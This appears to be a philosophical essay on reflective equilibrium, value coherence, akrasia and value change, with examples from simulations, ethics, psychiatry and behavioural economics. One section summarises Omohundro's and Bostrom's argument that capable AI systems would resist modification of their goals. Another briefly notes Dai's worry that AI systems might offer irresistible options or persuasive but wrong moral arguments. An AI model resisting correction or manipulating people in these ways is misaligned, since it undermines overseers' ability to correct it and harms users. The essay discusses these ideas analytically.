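Rawls started the process only from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Most of what the gambler thinks on Friday night would fail this test. Rawls also set aside hesitant judgements, but this exclusion is more doubtful. *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone on the far right who feels a faint pull towards equality. Excluding that weak judgement at the start would remove the one thing that might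 have changed his mind.

A person who only makes their existing judgements consistent reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide one, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from subjects such as psychology and economics. Daniels added that these background theories need some support beyond the judgements they are used to justify. For example, the gambler's belief that married people's money is shared gives his guilt about the rent extra support if he holds it because his wife's wages pay for the food, but not if he holds it only because he feels guilty.

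Greater cognitive capability should help with all of this. Someone with 100 opinions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios to check for conflicts, and Lewis's three beliefs about the street and the railway conflicted only when taken together. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever consider every plausible principle, but a more capable person could consider more of them and make fewer mistakes about what each implies. However, noticing that two views conflict doesn't show which one to revise, and a person who knows more principles also has more ways to resolve the conflict.

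### A model of reflection

Descriptions of the method are usually too vague to show where it would lead. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. A simulated agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a smaller set of principles that imply other sentences. The agent tries to maximise a score,

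Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the agent's commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory has few principles that imply a lot. Faithfulness measures how many of the agent's original commitments it has kept. The agent chooses the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. It always stops eventually, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

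The examples use seven sentences with no content, but we can supply content for one example. Suppose the agent starts with the principle that excitement comes first and the judgements that it should clear its debts, stop betting and keep its job. The principle implies that it should keep betting and keep the job that pays for the bets. A rival principle, that the family's security comes first, implies all three judgements. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, the agent adopts the rival principle and drops the excitement principle, for a score of 0.998. Keeping the excitement principle would have meant dropping the judgements about betting and debt, for a score of 0.992.

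In another example, the agent starts with five commitments, none of which implies another. Two outcomes have equally high scores, and a random choice determines which one the agent reaches. Along the way, it gives up a commitment that contradicts nothing else it believes, because a theory with one principle is simpler than a theory with two. A person who reasoned like this might stop caring about an old friendship just because it didn't fit the rest of their values.

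Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting points, and 95% of the runs ended at the best available score. When they instead varied the weights at random, 88% did. But the best score depends on the weights, and nobody knows what weights a person should use. Someone who gives more weight to faithfulness will keep more of their original views, and nothing in the model makes that a mistake.

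### Do different starting points converge?

Researchers later ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated networks of seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments. They looked for full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, and no other combination has a higher score. About half of the 26,000 starting sets led to one. Of these, 77% always led to the same equilibrium, and the rest could lead to different ones depending on how the agent broke ties. When each of a network's two starting sets always led to one equilibrium, the two equilibria matched only 27% of the time.

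Reflection brought the agents closer together. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at equilibrium. In a separate test, the researchers tried every possible starting set in 30 networks. In a typical network, about 870 starting sets led to full equilibria, but only 22 of these equilibria were different. Even so, for every sentence in every network, at least one starting set led the agent to accept it and another to reject it.

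A second model gave a similar result. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly hard to get a whole community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Real people might converge more than these agents, because they share a biology and often a culture, whereas the simulated agents started with random opinions. The gambler's views on Monday and Friday also overlap far more than two random sets would. But people have many more than seven opinions, which allows more ties, and they keep hearing new arguments. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum post, suggests that a person's moral views might settle in different places depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or might never settle because reviewing old arguments keeps changing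 their mind. The simulated agents are guaranteed to settle only because they have a fixed list of sentences and a fixed way of scoring them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers, which suggests that order matters to real people too. In a later study, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that neither reflection nor expertise reduced these effects. A philosopher who knew about the effects could try to correct for them, for example by working through the same cases in several orders. But if the verdicts differed, they would still have to decide which to trust.

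### A desire that no argument removes

The simulations leave out desire, which is their most important omission for this report's question. Their agents hold only sentences, so the gambler's craving could appear only as something like "a bet tonight would be worth it". An agent can delete that sentence as soon as doing so raises its score, but people can't delete a craving this way.

We can see what difference this makes by changing the earlier example so that the agent is unable to give up the principle that excitement comes first. It can still adopt the principle about its family's security and live with the contradiction. That creates one mismatch among seven sentences, which costs α₁ × (1/7)², or α₁/49. Alternatively, it can rebuild its values around excitement and give up the two judgements that don't fit, which costs α₃ × (2/7)², or 4α₃/49. The agent therefore does better to remain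 divided only if

α₁ < 4α₃.

With the weights of Beisbart and colleagues, α₁ (0.35) is less than 4α₃ (0.4), so the agent stays divided, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The later simulations kept α₃ at 0.1 but used 0.55 for α₁, which is more than 4α₃, so the agent would do better to embrace the craving and become a willing addict.

An agent that changes its theory and its commitments one at a time would never discover this, because either change alone lowers its score. An agent that could compare every combination at once would find the higher score and give up its objections to betting. In this example, the craving can't change and the agent strongly prefers coherence, so more reasoning power removes the conflict by removing the values that opposed the craving. This is only a toy example, and a real gambler has many more than two reasons to stop.

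### Can an equilibrium be unreasonable?

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more general problem in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They imagined someone who sincerely judges that people are morally required to kill at random. This person could be calm, confident and well informed about the facts, with nothing to gain from the answer, so the judgement would pass Rawls's tests. If the person then adjusted their other views to fit it, their values might end up coherent and still require random killing.

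One reply is to exclude unreasonable judgements at the start. Most defenders of the method reject this, because we would need to know which judgements are reasonable before starting the process that is meant to tell us. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead emphasised how much the process can do. Someone who has considered the alternatives and objections to their view is more justified in holding it than someone who hasn't. It is also hard to see how a belief that we must kill at random could fit with much else a normal person believes.

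Carl Knight compared this person to a scientist so committed to creationism that no evidence could change their mind. The scientist's conclusions would be unreasonable even if the scientist appeared to follow the usual procedures, but this would not discredit those procedures. Yuri Cath suggested that a strange conclusion may not be unreasonable for someone whose starting beliefs are so different from ours.

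Scanlon also pointed out that we can accept that someone reflected conscientiously without accepting that they are justified. We can look for where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. This seems right, but it means we have to judge their values by our own. It also suggests a limit to what greater capability can do. A cleverer person would be better at finding the implications of their judgements, but if they don't start with a judgement that opposes killing, and no argument leads them to one, they may never find a reason not to kill.

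### Replacing many values with a few

The agents in the model often gain coherence by adopting a simple principle and dropping whatever doesn't fit. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks something similar happens to people's values, and might happen to those of AI systems. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how people come to see their earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who dislikes litter, whaling and the felling of an old wood might come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and then care about damage to nature that she had never noticed.

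Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Many utilitarians started with much the same moral intuitions as other people. Utilitarianism explains many of those intuitions and resolves conflicts between them. But a utilitarian who used to value honesty for its own sake may come to see it as merely useful, and start lying whenever a lie would do more good. Her values are now more coherent, but they have changed in a way that would have appalled her earlier self.

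Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and keeping one's existing values, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarians have to accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant, so he thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity. People also seem to simplify some kinds of value more than others. They may look for a general theory of justice, but hardly anyone looks for a theory that explains their tastes in food.

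One commenter on Ngo's post asked why anyone would make such a change. Someone who loves two friends might support policies that help everyone, because those policies will help her friends too, but she would have no reason to start caring about everyone equally. She could use the broader aim as a shortcut and check now and then that it still served her friends. The commenter thought that people forget which aim came first, and that a perfect reasoner would not.

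One reply in the same discussion was that people's original values are often too vague to preserve exactly. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no settled view about what to do when they conflict, or even about what counts as a lie. If she wants an answer, she has to add something to her values. That seems a good reason to clarify her values, but it doesn't show that she should replace them with one simpler value. She could decide that kindness comes first at a deathbed and honesty in court. Another commenter compared this to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and acquire more exceptions with practice.

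Exceptions take effort to learn and remember, so people with limited memories have more reason to simplify their values. Ngo expects early AI systems to be more conservative about their values than people are, partly because human brains are smaller and learn from less data. By the same reasoning, a person with a much better memory might feel less pressure to simplify, and could make their values coherent by working out the exceptions. A person who became better at abstract reasoning might simplify more, because they would find it easier to think of general principles and to see which values didn't fit.

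Ngo admits that the theory is very speculative. He also describes a process that makes values narrower, as when someone who cares about friendship in general gradually comes to care mainly about a few friends. Both processes can remove a value altogether. If all but one of a person's values fit under a single principle, dropping the remaining one would make the whole set much simpler. The value that doesn't fit might be the gambler's betting or a ruthless businessman's affection for his brother.

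### Why not protect the values one has?

According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently capable agent would not let its values change like this. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals from modification. Bostrom explained why in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, whatever they are. The argument applies only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. An agent whose final goal is to cure a disease will readily switch treatments, but it should resist becoming indifferent to the disease.

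If this applied to people, greater capability should make their values more stable, since a more capable person would be better at predicting and preventing changes to their values. But Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. One reason is that they don't know exactly what their goals are. Their goals may also conflict, and they may want to change some to reduce the conflict.

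People can also have goals about what their goals should be. A couple who don't particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. They might want to become people who love someone in that way, or they might want to be parents and accept the change as part of it. An agent can therefore have a good reason to change its own goals. Bostrom lists other reasons. The agent might want to become trustworthy so that others will make deals with it, or to drop a goal that takes up memory and rarely affects what it does. Dropping such a goal is close to Ngo's simplification, so even an agent that normally protects its goals might simplify them.

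The argument works best for an agent with clear goals and the power to protect them, and the gambler has neither. He can protect Monday's resolution with a block at the bank, or Friday's desire to bet with hidden money. Greater capability would make him better at both, and his values might end up more stable simply because the measures protecting one motive had shut out the other.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

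People may also accept a series of changes whose overall result they would have refused. Yudkowsky uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" (2012), the writer Scott Alexander imagined offering him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he might accept. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered a second pill.

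Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose there are 100 pills, and each payment does 1 unit of good. The original Gandhi thinks that the *n*th pill does 0.945 + 0.01*n* units of harm, so he would like to take five and stop, since the sixth would do 1.005. But each pill makes him give the harm 1% less of its original weight. If he considers only the next pill each time, he takes the *n*th one whenever

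(1 − (*n* − 1)/100) × (0.945 + 0.01*n*) < 1.

After five pills, he counts the harm of the sixth as 0.95 × 1.005, or about 0.955, so he takes it. The harm he counts stays below 1 for every later pill too, so he takes all 100 and ends up with no reluctance to murder.

A Gandhi with more foresight would do much better. After 39 pills, he would refuse the 40th because he would know that taking it would lead him to take the rest. After 19, he would refuse the 20th because it would lead him to 39. After seven, he would refuse the eighth because it would lead him to 19, so he would stop at seven.

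| How Gandhi decides | Pills taken | Net good, by his original values |
|---|---|---|
| Binds himself at the start | 5 | 0.125 |
| Foresees his later choices | 7 | 0.105 |
| Considers only the next pill | 100 | −45 |

Foresight made the woman with the film ticket worse off, but in Gandhi's case it prevents almost all the harm. The result also depends on how quickly the pills become more harmful. If each did 0.05 more harm than the last instead of 0.01, and Gandhi still wanted to stop at five, he would take only one pill too many even without foresight. Small changes lead to disaster only if a person's objections weaken faster than the reasons for objecting grow.

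Alexander recommended that Gandhi choose a limit in advance, such as remaining 95% as reluctant as he is now, and find a way to bind himself to it. People do something similar when they decide before taking a well-paid job what they would never do for the company. But Gandhi has the advantage of knowing exactly what each pill will do to him.

### Values one can't assess in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul argued that for some choices nobody can know this. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love their new lives, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try it. You might imagine you would hate drinking blood, but after the change you would have a vampire's tastes. Paul thinks having a child can be like this too, because it can teach a person something they couldn't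 have learned any other way and change what they care about most.

People usually decide by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and choosing the best. Paul argues that they can't do this with a transformative experience, because they don't know what it would be like or what they would value afterwards. A person offered a large increase in intelligence would be in the same position. They might come to love kinds of mathematics or music they can't imagine now, and find their present friends dull.

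Critics reply that people can rely on evidence from others. If nearly everyone who has had the treatment is glad of it, that seems a good reason to have it. But the vampires and the willing addict are glad too, so being glad afterwards doesn't by itself show that the change was good. Paul also objects that someone who makes such a personal decision from statistics alone ignores their own point of view. She suggests that they ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like.

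The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should instead give some weight to their past, present and future values when they decide. This seems reasonable for prospective parents, who can expect to love their child. It is harder to apply to Gandhi, because someone would have to decide how much the wishes of a future Gandhi who doesn't mind murder should count. Paul's problem matters less for the gambler who wants to stop, since he can remember what it was like not to bet.

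### Values under unfamiliar conditions

In "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018), the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that human values may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, just as a machine-learning system can fail badly on data unlike the data it learned from. Those values developed in people who had limited power and heard mostly ordinary arguments. If AI systems suddenly gave people much more power, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might give more or less random answers.

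Dai also thought that a helpful AI system could cause this by accident. It might offer options that are irresistible to some part of a person's motivation, like a much more addictive video game. When asked for moral advice, it might give wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. A person's own greater capability might bring a similar danger. For example, a cleverer gambler may think of more excuses to bet.

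This worry is difficult to test directly, but addictive drugs may be a small-scale example, because the "wanting" system they act on developed without them. People have learned to live with many unfamiliar powers, from cars to contraception, but they had years or decades to see the effects and argue about them. A person whose abilities grew very quickly might not have that much time.

### Changing slowly and reversibly

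Someone who sees these dangers could make changes gradually. They could improve their memory a little, wait a year, and then ask whether they still cared about the same people and kept the same promises. If a change turned out badly, they could reverse it. Going gradually would help with Paul's problem, because they would learn what the change was like before going further, and with Dai's, because their values would have time to adapt.

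However, the murder pill also works gradually. At each step, Gandhi compares himself with who he was one pill ago and sees hardly any difference. Going slowly protects him only if he compares himself with who he was at the start. That would be easier if he had written down his values before the first pill or asked an old friend to judge.

The ability to reverse a change is also of little use to someone who no longer wants to reverse it. Many of the Parkinson's patients who started gambling while taking dopamine agonists did not think they had a problem, so they would have had no reason to ask for a different drug. A temporary change is safer because it ends regardless of what the person has come to want. Someone who takes a drug that wears off overnight can decide about the next dose in something like their original state of mind. Before a lasting change, a person could give someone they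 trust the right to reverse it, although the trusted person might mistake an improvement for a loss.

Judging every change by one's original values would also be too strict. A ten-year-old who could veto any change to his values might refuse to become an adult who would rather read the news than play with trains. Most adults are glad they didn't have that power as children, but they are judging by the values they grew into.

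## Are more coherent values better values?

Adults are usually glad of the values they grew into, but people with terrible values are often glad of theirs too. Few people would object to the gambler's considered values overriding his impulse to bet, because hardly anyone thinks he should lose the rent. Letting considered values override an impulse seems much harder to defend when the values are cruel and the impulse is kind.

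### Huck Finn, Himmler and Jonathan Edwards

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn uses a raft to help his friend Jim escape slavery. Huck has never heard anyone question slavery, so he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who has done him no harm. He decides to turn Jim in, feels much better, and sets off in a canoe. Then Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and concludes that he himself is too weak to do right.

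In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) points out that every reason Huck can give is a reason to turn Jim in, and that only his sympathy holds him back. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who also seems to have felt some sympathy for the people he had murdered. Himmler told his generals that it was glorious to have seen hundreds of corpses lying together and "to have remained decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor blamed on this inner conflict. If strength of will means acting on one's principles despite strong feelings, Himmler had the strength of will that Huck lacked.

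Bennett's third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who believed that sinners deserve to suffer in hell for ever. Edwards argued that God is infinitely excellent, so any offence against him is infinitely bad and calls for infinite punishment. He also expected the saints in heaven to enjoy watching this. Unlike the other two, he seems to have felt no conflict. Bennett admires his intellectual energy but thinks his morality was even worse than Himmler's. Edwards was very able and his values were highly coherent, but neither led him to question eternal torture. Still, three hand-picked cases, one of them fictional, can't show that coherence or ability makes people worse.

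Huck decides to forget about morality and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this is a mistake even for someone so kind, because principles can stop people from behaving badly when they are angry or depressed. He would rather people checked their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from a keen soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win, since a mother should hand her sick, screaming child to the doctor however much she wants to hold on. He gives no general rule for deciding which should give way.

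### Is it always irrational to act against one's judgement?

Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling rather than a reason. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) takes this to mean that when sympathy wins, irrationality defeats reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly disagrees, arguing in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck has listened to Jim's hopes and fears for so long that he has come to see Jim as a person, without noticing the change. On her account, Huck is reluctant to betray Jim because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is an excellent reason not to betray him.

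Whether Arpaly is right about Huck depends partly on what Huck would have done for someone else. If he would have handed over a runaway he found annoying, he was probably just protecting a friend.

Arpaly's other well-known example, from "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000), is a student called Emily. Emily believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she feels increasingly restless and sad. She has good reason to feel this way, because the research doesn't use her talents and her interests lie elsewhere. She hasn't thought about these reasons when she quits on an impulse, and she calls herself lazy for quitting. Years later, she realises what had been wrong and thinks her only mistake was staying so long.

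The traditional view is that people who act against their judgement of what is best, all things considered, are irrational because they are at odds with themselves. Tenenbaum attributes a version of this view to Davidson. Arpaly can accept that Emily was at odds with herself when she quit, but staying would have gone against far more of what she cared about. In a passage that the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, Arpaly writes that following one's best judgement can be significantly irrational, while going against it would be "only trivially so".

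It doesn't follow that people should usually trust their feelings over their judgement. Suppose that Emily's judgement is right about such questions 90% of the time and her feelings are right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that her judgement is right is

(0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%.

If her judgement is right only 60% of the time, perhaps because she has always taken her parents' ambitions for granted, this falls to 39%. People may therefore be sensible to follow their judgement in general but wrong to follow it on subjects where it is poor.

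Emily's case also differs from the gambler's because her restlessness came from facts she would accept as reasons to leave if she thought about them. His craving comes from things like the pub and the football, which he wouldn't offer as reasons to bet. But this difference is hard to see at the time. *acting rationally* (2019), a blog post about Arpaly's paper, suggests that someone dissatisfied with their own conclusion should ask whether they have overlooked a good reason. The gambler could ask himself this on Friday too, although he might answer with an excuse.

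### The case for governing oneself

Other philosophers think something is missing when a person does the right thing as Emily did. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that a movement counts as a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not merely from some force inside them. She compares people to cities. If one Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war, because a city acts only through its constitution. Similarly, people make themselves into agents by choosing according to principles they accept.

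Michael Bratman, in *Structures of Agency* (2007), gives this role to plans and policies, including policies about which desires to treat as reasons. He thinks such policies can establish where a person stands because they connect the person's actions and intentions over time. If the gambler has a policy of giving his craving no weight, the policy connects what he does this week with what he intends for next year, which the craving doesn't do. This is a better answer than Frankfurt's to Watson's question of why one desire should have authority over another.

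However, Himmler had policies too, and Bratman's theory of self-governance allows that people may govern themselves in pursuit of something monstrous. Korsgaard, by contrast, argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. In her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could live by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard replied that the code does bind him, but that he has a deeper obligation to give it up, which he would discover if he reflected far enough.

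Korsgaard argues that valuing oneself requires valuing everyone. If she is right, Himmler's values were less coherent than they seemed. But many philosophers reject her argument, and if it fails, a person could reflect for a lifetime and settle on values that are coherent and cruel.

Emily does seem to have missed out on something, since it would have been better if she had understood her unhappiness and then decided to leave. But if her only alternative was to control herself and stay, she was better off quitting on impulse. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) suggests a way to avoid this choice between impulse and judgement. It argues that people can rationally hold two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and can rationally act on the narrower one. On Friday, the gambler might therefore be acting on one of his own best judgements, though it covers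 only that evening.

### When an illness may have produced the value

People with anorexia often show remarkable control in pursuit of a goal that may kill them. In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients a standard test of their ability to understand a treatment, weigh it up and make a choice. According to *The ability to value*, patients with anorexia frequently pass such tests. Tan and colleagues found some difficulties in the patients' thinking, but they also found that the disorder seemed to change what patients valued, which a test of reasoning isn't designed to detect.

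Such a patient doesn't need more self-control or patience, and people with anorexia already tend to discount delayed rewards less than others. Better reasoning might only help her to hide food from her family. Coherence doesn't favour recovery either. If she loses interest in her friends and studies as the illness gets worse, her remaining values may fit together better than before.

So if the wish to be thin isn't really hers, something other than coherence must show it. One suggestion is to look at the value itself. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* proposes adding "psychopathological values" to the assessment, so that doctors could find that a patient who refuses life-saving treatment lacks capacity. It claims that this would spare them from having to choose between respecting her wishes and saving her life, but they would face the same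 dilemma in deciding which values are pathological. *The ability to value* objects that it isn't for clinicians to decide which values are correct. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports another objection, that some assessments are circular because they presume incapacity from the diagnosis.

A second suggestion is to judge a value by its source. Every value has some cause, and a bad-sounding one, such as an illness, doesn't seem enough to discredit a value. Owen's opposition to war, for example, came from a horrifying experience. The cause seems to matter mainly if the person would disown the value after learning where it came from. Some patients with anorexia would, but others think of the illness as part of who they are.

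A third is to ask what patients think later. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women and noted earlier research suggesting that patients can later change their minds about compulsion. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reviews papers on treating unwilling patients, in which "retrospective gratitude" is a recurring theme. Gratitude alone is weak evidence, because Paul's vampires were grateful too. The evidence is stronger if the patient didn't care about being thin before the illness, stopped caring once she had recovered, and didn't miss caring, but nobody can apply this test while she is still ill.

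Another test is whether the value responds to anything. Huck's reluctance grew as he got to know Jim, but Himmler's principles didn't change even though he admitted how much suffering they caused. Someone with anorexia may reach her target weight and immediately set a lower one, which makes the desire look compulsive. This test isn't perfect either, since people admire someone who would refuse to torture a prisoner whatever the argument.

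We have some reason to doubt a value when several of these tests count against it. In practice, doctors may not need to decide which of a patient's conflicting desires are authentic. As *The ability to value* notes, many patients want very much to be thin but also don't want to die, so a doctor can appeal to their existing wish to live.

### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

Even ordinary values can be coherent without a good basis. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those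 in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

In another experiment, 90 students heard an unpleasant noise and named the lowest payment they would accept to listen to more of it. Half priced the shortest noise first, and the other half priced the longest first.

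| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short to long | $3.78 for 100 seconds | $5.56 for 300 seconds | $7.15 for 600 seconds |
| Long to short | $5.16 for 600 seconds | $3.65 for 300 seconds | $2.01 for 100 seconds |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises. But one group wanted $5.56 for 300 seconds of noise and the other wanted $3.65, because each had adjusted its price from a different starting point. Ariely and colleagues think that people often have little basis for their first choice but keep later choices consistent with it. They point out that someone who remembered all their earlier choices and wanted to avoid contradictions would always choose consistently, whatever their first choice was. A better memory could therefore raise a person's score on GARP without making their preferences any less arbitrary.

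Later studies have found weaker effects. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students in Bologna. In the original, participants who first considered a payment of 50 cents then asked for 50% more than those who first considered 10 cents. In Bologna the difference was 29%, which was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers stopped capping very high prices. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the new experiment was too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one, partly because nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the original figure was correct, and nobody can reanalyse the original data because they have been lost.

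The wider evidence suggests that starting numbers affect people's judgements mainly when people think the numbers are informative. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect on what people would pay or accept, smaller than in the early studies and weaker for random numbers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers judgements of all kinds and finds a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none for random numbers. *Replicating anchoring effects* describes experiments by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on lotteries. People can think a number is informative even when it is obviously irrelevant, as a social security number is to the price of a keyboard. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said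 they had thought such a number was informative.

Prices also differ from values. The students' starting numbers changed how much money they wanted for listening to the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample. Still, few people are that unsure about their families or their debts.

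Greater knowledge may make people less dependent on an arbitrary starting number. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that such a number affected wage demands more among people with less education and less work experience. The gambler might similarly think £50 is a normal bet only because a friend bet £50 on his first night. Learning what other people can afford to lose could correct that, but making his later bets consistent with the first would not.

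### Judging someone else's real self

In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Jim calls Huck the true Huck as Huck paddles off to betray him. Most readers would agree that the real Huck is Jim's friend and that his sense that he should turn Jim in comes from the society that raised him, but they may think so because they disapprove of slavery.

In "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked participants about people who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became devoted, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to say that a person's true self had emerged when the change was for the better. Liberals and conservatives who disagreed about which change was better also tended to disagree about which one revealed the true self.

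One of the experiments was about a man whose beliefs about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. In one version he thought it was wrong but was attracted to men, and in another he thought it was acceptable but had negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the part of him that accepted homosexuality as his true self, whether that was the belief or the feeling. So the participants didn't consistently identify a person with either their considered judgement or their impulses. In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also tended to see the true self as good.

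These experiments show that observers who sort someone's desires into values and impulses may unknowingly be sorting them by whether they like them, though they don't show that the participants were wrong about any particular person. A doctor may call a wish to be thin a symptom and a wish to run marathons a value. Someone who enjoys gambling may think that a gambler's guilt doesn't reflect the gambler's own values. One safeguard is to imagine the opposite desire held in the same way. If the doctor would accept a patient's calm and settled wish to recover as her own, he should explain why an equally calm and settled wish not to recover is different.

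The philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried about the political version of this mistake in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). He argued that once rulers claim to know what people's real selves want, they can ignore what people say and coerce them in the name of the people's own freedom. His fear is a reason to prefer what a person says about their own desires to what an observer infers, unless there is specific evidence that something has distorted the person's judgement. It doesn't rule out helping someone who has asked for help, such as the gambler on Monday.

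### Should people resolve every conflict?

Berlin also believed that some good things can't be fully combined. A society can't have complete liberty and complete equality, and a person may not be able to give enough to both a demanding vocation and a family. If he was right, someone whose values conflict may be seeing the situation accurately. They could remove the conflict only if they stopped caring about something that matters.

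Bernard Williams made a related point in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). When two beliefs conflict and a person learns that one is false, they have no reason to hold on to it. Lewis had nothing to regret when he found out which way his street ran. But when someone has to break a promise to one friend to help another in an emergency, the promise still matters. They can be sure they made the right choice and still feel they owe the first friend something. Williams thought in this respect moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs, and that a theory that leaves no room for such regret is mistaken.

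Ruth Chang argued in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that some options can't be ranked, even as equals. Suppose a graduate finds a career in law neither better nor worse than one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year should make law the better choice. But the £500 may not settle her choice, even though she would rather have it. Chang calls such careers "on a par". Other philosophers think that "better" is too vague for the comparison to have an answer, or that the graduate doesn't know her own preferences yet.

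Leaving such a conflict open can cost a person money. Suppose the graduate has the law job with the extra £500. Philosophy seems no worse, so she switches to it. Law without the £500 also seems no worse than philosophy, so she switches again and ends up in her original job with £500 a year less. She can avoid this without ranking the careers if she remembers what she gave up and refuses any switch that leaves her with a worse version of it. Chang suggests that she can commit herself to one career and thereby give herself a reason to prefer it. A good memory helps with the first solution, but the second requires a commitment that reasoning can't make for her.

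Unresolved conflict also seems to make people unhappy. In "Conflict Among Personal Strivings" (1988), Robert Emmons and Laura King asked students to list what they were typically trying to do and how far each aim interfered with the others. Those with more conflict reported more negative moods and more physical complaints. They also tended to brood over conflicting aims and act on them less. The study was small and can't show whether the conflict or the unhappiness came first, since people who are already depressed may find their aims harder to combine.

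Even if inner conflict does make people unhappy, that doesn't show which side should give way. Himmler would probably have had fewer stomach convulsions if he had felt no pity at all, but that coherence would have been no better for anyone else.

The pluralists' argument supports keeping a conflict only when the person would endorse both sides of it. Someone who turns down a job abroad to look after her father may still regret it years later. If she stopped regretting it because she no longer cared about the work, her values would be more coherent, but she would have lost something she valued. The gambler would lose some excitement if his craving disappeared, but he would probably not want the craving back.

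## Does help from AI systems serve considered values or impulses?

A person with conflicting desires can now ask an AI system what to do, and can often get the system to do it. This adds to the person's cognitive capability without changing their own memory, reasoning or self-control. Whether it brings their actions closer to their considered values depends on which desires it helps them act on.

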